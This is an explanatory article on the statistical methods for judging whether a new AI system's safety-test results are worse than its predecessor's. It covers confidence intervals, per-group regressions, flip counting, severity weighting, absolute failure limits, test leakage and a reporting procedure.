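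The 7.5% and the 11% belong to different classes because they come from different tests. But both versions contain c and d, so evaluators who give each group its own version number can keep comparing results on those two. If the maintainers also changed the grader for version 2, even that comparison would be invalid until someone regraded the old system's outputs with the new grader.

An unchanged grader can still be unreliable. In one experiment by Grynets and colleagues, a language model judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items it regraded, even with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. That many reversals could create or hide a rise from 2% to 9%, so people should check a sample of both the passes and the failures in group a.

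### Which changes are larger than chance

A 95% interval for each change shows how much of it could be chance. The intervals here come from a score method, which works reasonably well when failures are rare. In group a, the old system's rate of 2% has an interval of its own from 0.8% to 5.0%, and the new system's 9% has one from 5.8% to 13.8%. The limits for the change of 7 points combine the distances between each rate and its limits:

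lower limit = 7 − √((9 − 5.8)² + (5.0 − 2)²) ≈ 2.6

upper limit = 7 + √((13.8 − 9)² + (2 − 0.8)²) ≈ 11.9

Suppose the developer also set a three-point margin for "no worse" before testing. The new system meets it in a group if the one-sided 95% upper limit for the change is below three points.

| Group | Old | New | Change in points | 95% interval | One-sided upper limit | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
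| a | 2% | 9% | +7 | +2.6 to +11.9 | +11.1 | Worse |
| b | 3% | 2.5% | −0.5 | −4.2 to +3.1 | +2.4 | No worse |
| c | 10% | 4% | −6 | −11.3 to −1.0 | −1.8 | No worse, probably better |
| d | 15% | 6% | −9 | −15.2 to −3.0 | −4.0 | Better |
| e | 30% | 10% | −20 | −27.5 to −12.3 | −13.5 | Better |
| f | 25% | 24% | −1 | −9.4 to +7.4 | +6.1 | Unresolved |

The Bonferroni correction for six comparisons sets the significance level for each at 0.83%. Fisher's exact test gives about a 0.34% chance of a difference as large as the one in a if the two systems were equally safe there. The regression in a therefore remains significant after the correction, as do the gains in d and e, but the gain in c does not.

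The verdict is that the systems are incomparable, because the new one is worse in a and better in d and e.

Group b only narrowly meets the margin. If the new system had failed once more, the limit would have been 3.1 points and b would have been unresolved. The upper end of the two-sided interval is also 3.1, so an evaluator who used that interval would have left b unresolved with the same data. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, cautions that common benchmark analyses may rely on implicit assumptions or misstate their uncertainty. Evaluators should therefore choose both the margin and the type of interval before they see any results.

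Group f misses the margin, even though the new system failed slightly less often, because 200 trials are too few at failure rates near 25%. The miss isn't evidence of a regression. If both systems failed 25% of the time, the developer would need about 3,600 trials of each for a 90% chance of showing that the new one is no worse. Group f doesn't affect the verdict now, but once the developer repairs a, f will be the only group preventing a claim of dominance.

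### Different failures behind the same total

Each group's result is an average over prompts, so it can stay level while the failures move from some prompts to others. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip". Suppose both systems were tested on the same 200 prompts in f. If the new system's 48 failures were all among the 50 prompts that the old system failed, there would be no negative flips. If they were all on other prompts, the new system would have fixed 50 prompts and broken 48 of the 150 that the old system passed, a negative flip rate of 32%.

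Counting flips might also resolve f without new trials. The intervals above treat the two systems' results as independent, but a paired comparison is more precise if both systems tend to fail on the same prompts. By the usual approximation, f would meet the three-point margin if at most ten prompts switched from pass to fail and two more than that number switched from fail to pass. That conclusion would apply only to prompts like these 200, and some of the flips would be due to chance.

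Evaluators should also check groups that mix different kinds of input, because the results for each kind may move in opposite directions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT models succeeded 8% more often overall in the second of its two test phases. That figure combines an 18% increase for prompts with images and a 4% decrease for text-only prompts. Evaluators who find a split like this should report the two kinds of input as separate groups.

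### Unequal severity

A developer choosing between incomparable systems must decide how much each kind of failure matters. Across all six groups, the new system has 14 more failures than the old one in group a and 73 fewer in the other five. If all failures outside group a are equally serious, the old system is better when a failure in group a is more than 73/14 ≈ 5.2 times as serious as one elsewhere. On version 1 alone, the threshold is 31/14 ≈ 2.2.

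Evaluators can publish these thresholds and let decision-makers choose the weight. If *a* covers help with biological weapons and *e* covers insults, few decision-makers would consider a weight of five high enough.

Failures within a group can also become more or less serious while their number stays about the same. In three of the model families in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, the average severity of the harm clearly fell, but the change in the violation rate could have been chance. A report that counts only passes and failures would miss such changes in severity in either direction.

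### When an acceptable level comes first

A system can dominate its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release. If a failure could do serious harm, the developer should therefore set a maximum failure rate and apply it before comparing systems. Suppose the developer requires 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% in group a and below 15% in group e.

| System | Group a, maximum 5% | Group e, maximum 15% |
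|---|---|---|
| Old | Meets it (2%, upper limit 4.4%) | Fails (30%) |
| New | Fails (9%) | Meets it (10%, upper limit 14.0%) |

Neither system dominates the other, so both are on the Pareto front, but neither is acceptable. The developer should not release either one until it has repaired *a* in the new system or *e* in the old one. Grynets and colleagues also apply the two rules in this order, first excluding every model that violates a hard constraint and then computing the Pareto front from those that remain.

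The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, combines an absolute rule with a relative one. Developers who sign it may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment. This margin makes the requirement stricter, unlike a "no worse" margin, which relaxes it.

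The relative rule reduces some obligations, such as external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark of general or dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. This is a "no worse on any test" rule in which more capability counts as more risk.

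This kind of comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the reference model is safe. The code therefore requires the developer to know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If that model later stops qualifying as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

A fixed maximum also catches a series of small losses that each stay within the margin. But the report should include a regression even when the new system meets the maximum. If the maximum for a were 15%, the new system would meet it, but the rise from 2% to 9% would still show the developer that a protection had weakened.

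### A procedure for reporting

The example leads to a procedure with six steps.

1. Before testing, fix the margins, the maximum failure rates, the statistical methods and the run settings, and give each test group a version number.
2. Run the new system on the old tests and the old system on the new ones, in a single evaluation context.
3. Repeat the comparison on tests that an independent team has made and held back.
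4. For each group, record the change, its interval, the finding and the prompts that switched from pass to fail.
5. Report regressions first, then groups that are unresolved or not measured, then gains, and averages last.
6. Retire old tests from routine use if necessary, but keep them in an archive with the outputs, grades and settings.

OpenAI carried out part of the second step in September 2026. After updating some of its alignment evaluations, it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to the model's system card, the safety document published with the model. Later models can then be compared with Astra on the same tests, without using its earlier scores.

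The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives practical guidance on run settings on behalf of nine countries and the EU. Evaluators should always use the same graders and scoring criteria for every system. They may adapt prompts to each system if they want to measure the best it can do, but should tune them on different items from those used for the final results. The guidance mostly covers capability tests and excludes tests of safeguards, but its advice on record-keeping is just as useful for them. It recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, provider and settings, partly because two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

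An old system that is still available online may therefore differ from the one that produced the old results. A simple check is to rerun it on an archived group. If the results have clearly changed, the developer should treat the new results as measurements in a new context and not combine them with the old ones.

If the old system has been withdrawn, the developer can still run the new system on a to d and compare the results with the stored ones. This is the more important half of the comparison, and it is enough to find the regression in a. If the grader has changed, the developer can regrade the stored outputs with the new grader. Only e and f can't be compared, and the report should list them as "not measured" rather than give them a zero or an average.

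Such gaps are common. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) notes that each older model has measured scores in only a small subset of domains. Its method predicts the missing scores and labels them as predicted. A predicted score can help evaluators decide which tests to run, but it only weakly supports a claim that a system is no worse, because it relies on patterns in other results and a regression like the one in a breaks the pattern.

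Withdrawn systems are less of a problem when developers keep good archives. Signatories of the EU code must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers could store the prompts, outputs and grades with those records, which would keep them available long after most models had been withdrawn.

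Running the whole archive takes more work with every revision, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which items evaluators with limited resources should prioritize. One option is to screen each old group with a small random sample. For a group like a, the developer could run 50 trials and continue to 200 only if the system fails three or more. This would detect a true failure rate of 9% about 84% of the time, and would trigger unnecessary trials about 8% of the time if the rate were still 2%. A new system that passes the screen could still be worse than the old one.

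Old tests may also have leaked. Groups c and d have been in use the longest, so the new system could have learned some of their answers in training, while the old system had less opportunity to. If the new system improves on c but not on a similar unpublished group, a leak is a likely explanation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme to evaluate models on blind test data, beginning with vision-language models. Held-back tests also need protection when evaluators use them, because the prompts pass through the developer's servers. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories agree not to train on external evaluators' test runs without permission.

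When evaluators find a leak after testing, they can count the affected passes as failures or rerun those items without the leak. Anthropic did both when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. For the single-agent result, it counted three more unintended solutions as incorrect. For the multi-agent result, it found 11 unintended solutions and reran those items, and the model still solved eight. That score fell by 0.24 points, whereas counting all 11 as failures would have lowered it by about 0.9. Evaluators comparing two systems have to use the same treatment for both.

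The order of the findings matters because many readers stop at the first one. Anthropic updated its multi-turn safety tests for Claude Sonnet 5 and summarized the model's performance as comparable overall to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A summary like this can be accurate even if one group got worse, as group a did here. The report on the invented systems would therefore start with the rise in a from 2% to 9%, followed by the unresolved result for f, the gains in d and e, and finally the fall in the average from 20% to 11%.
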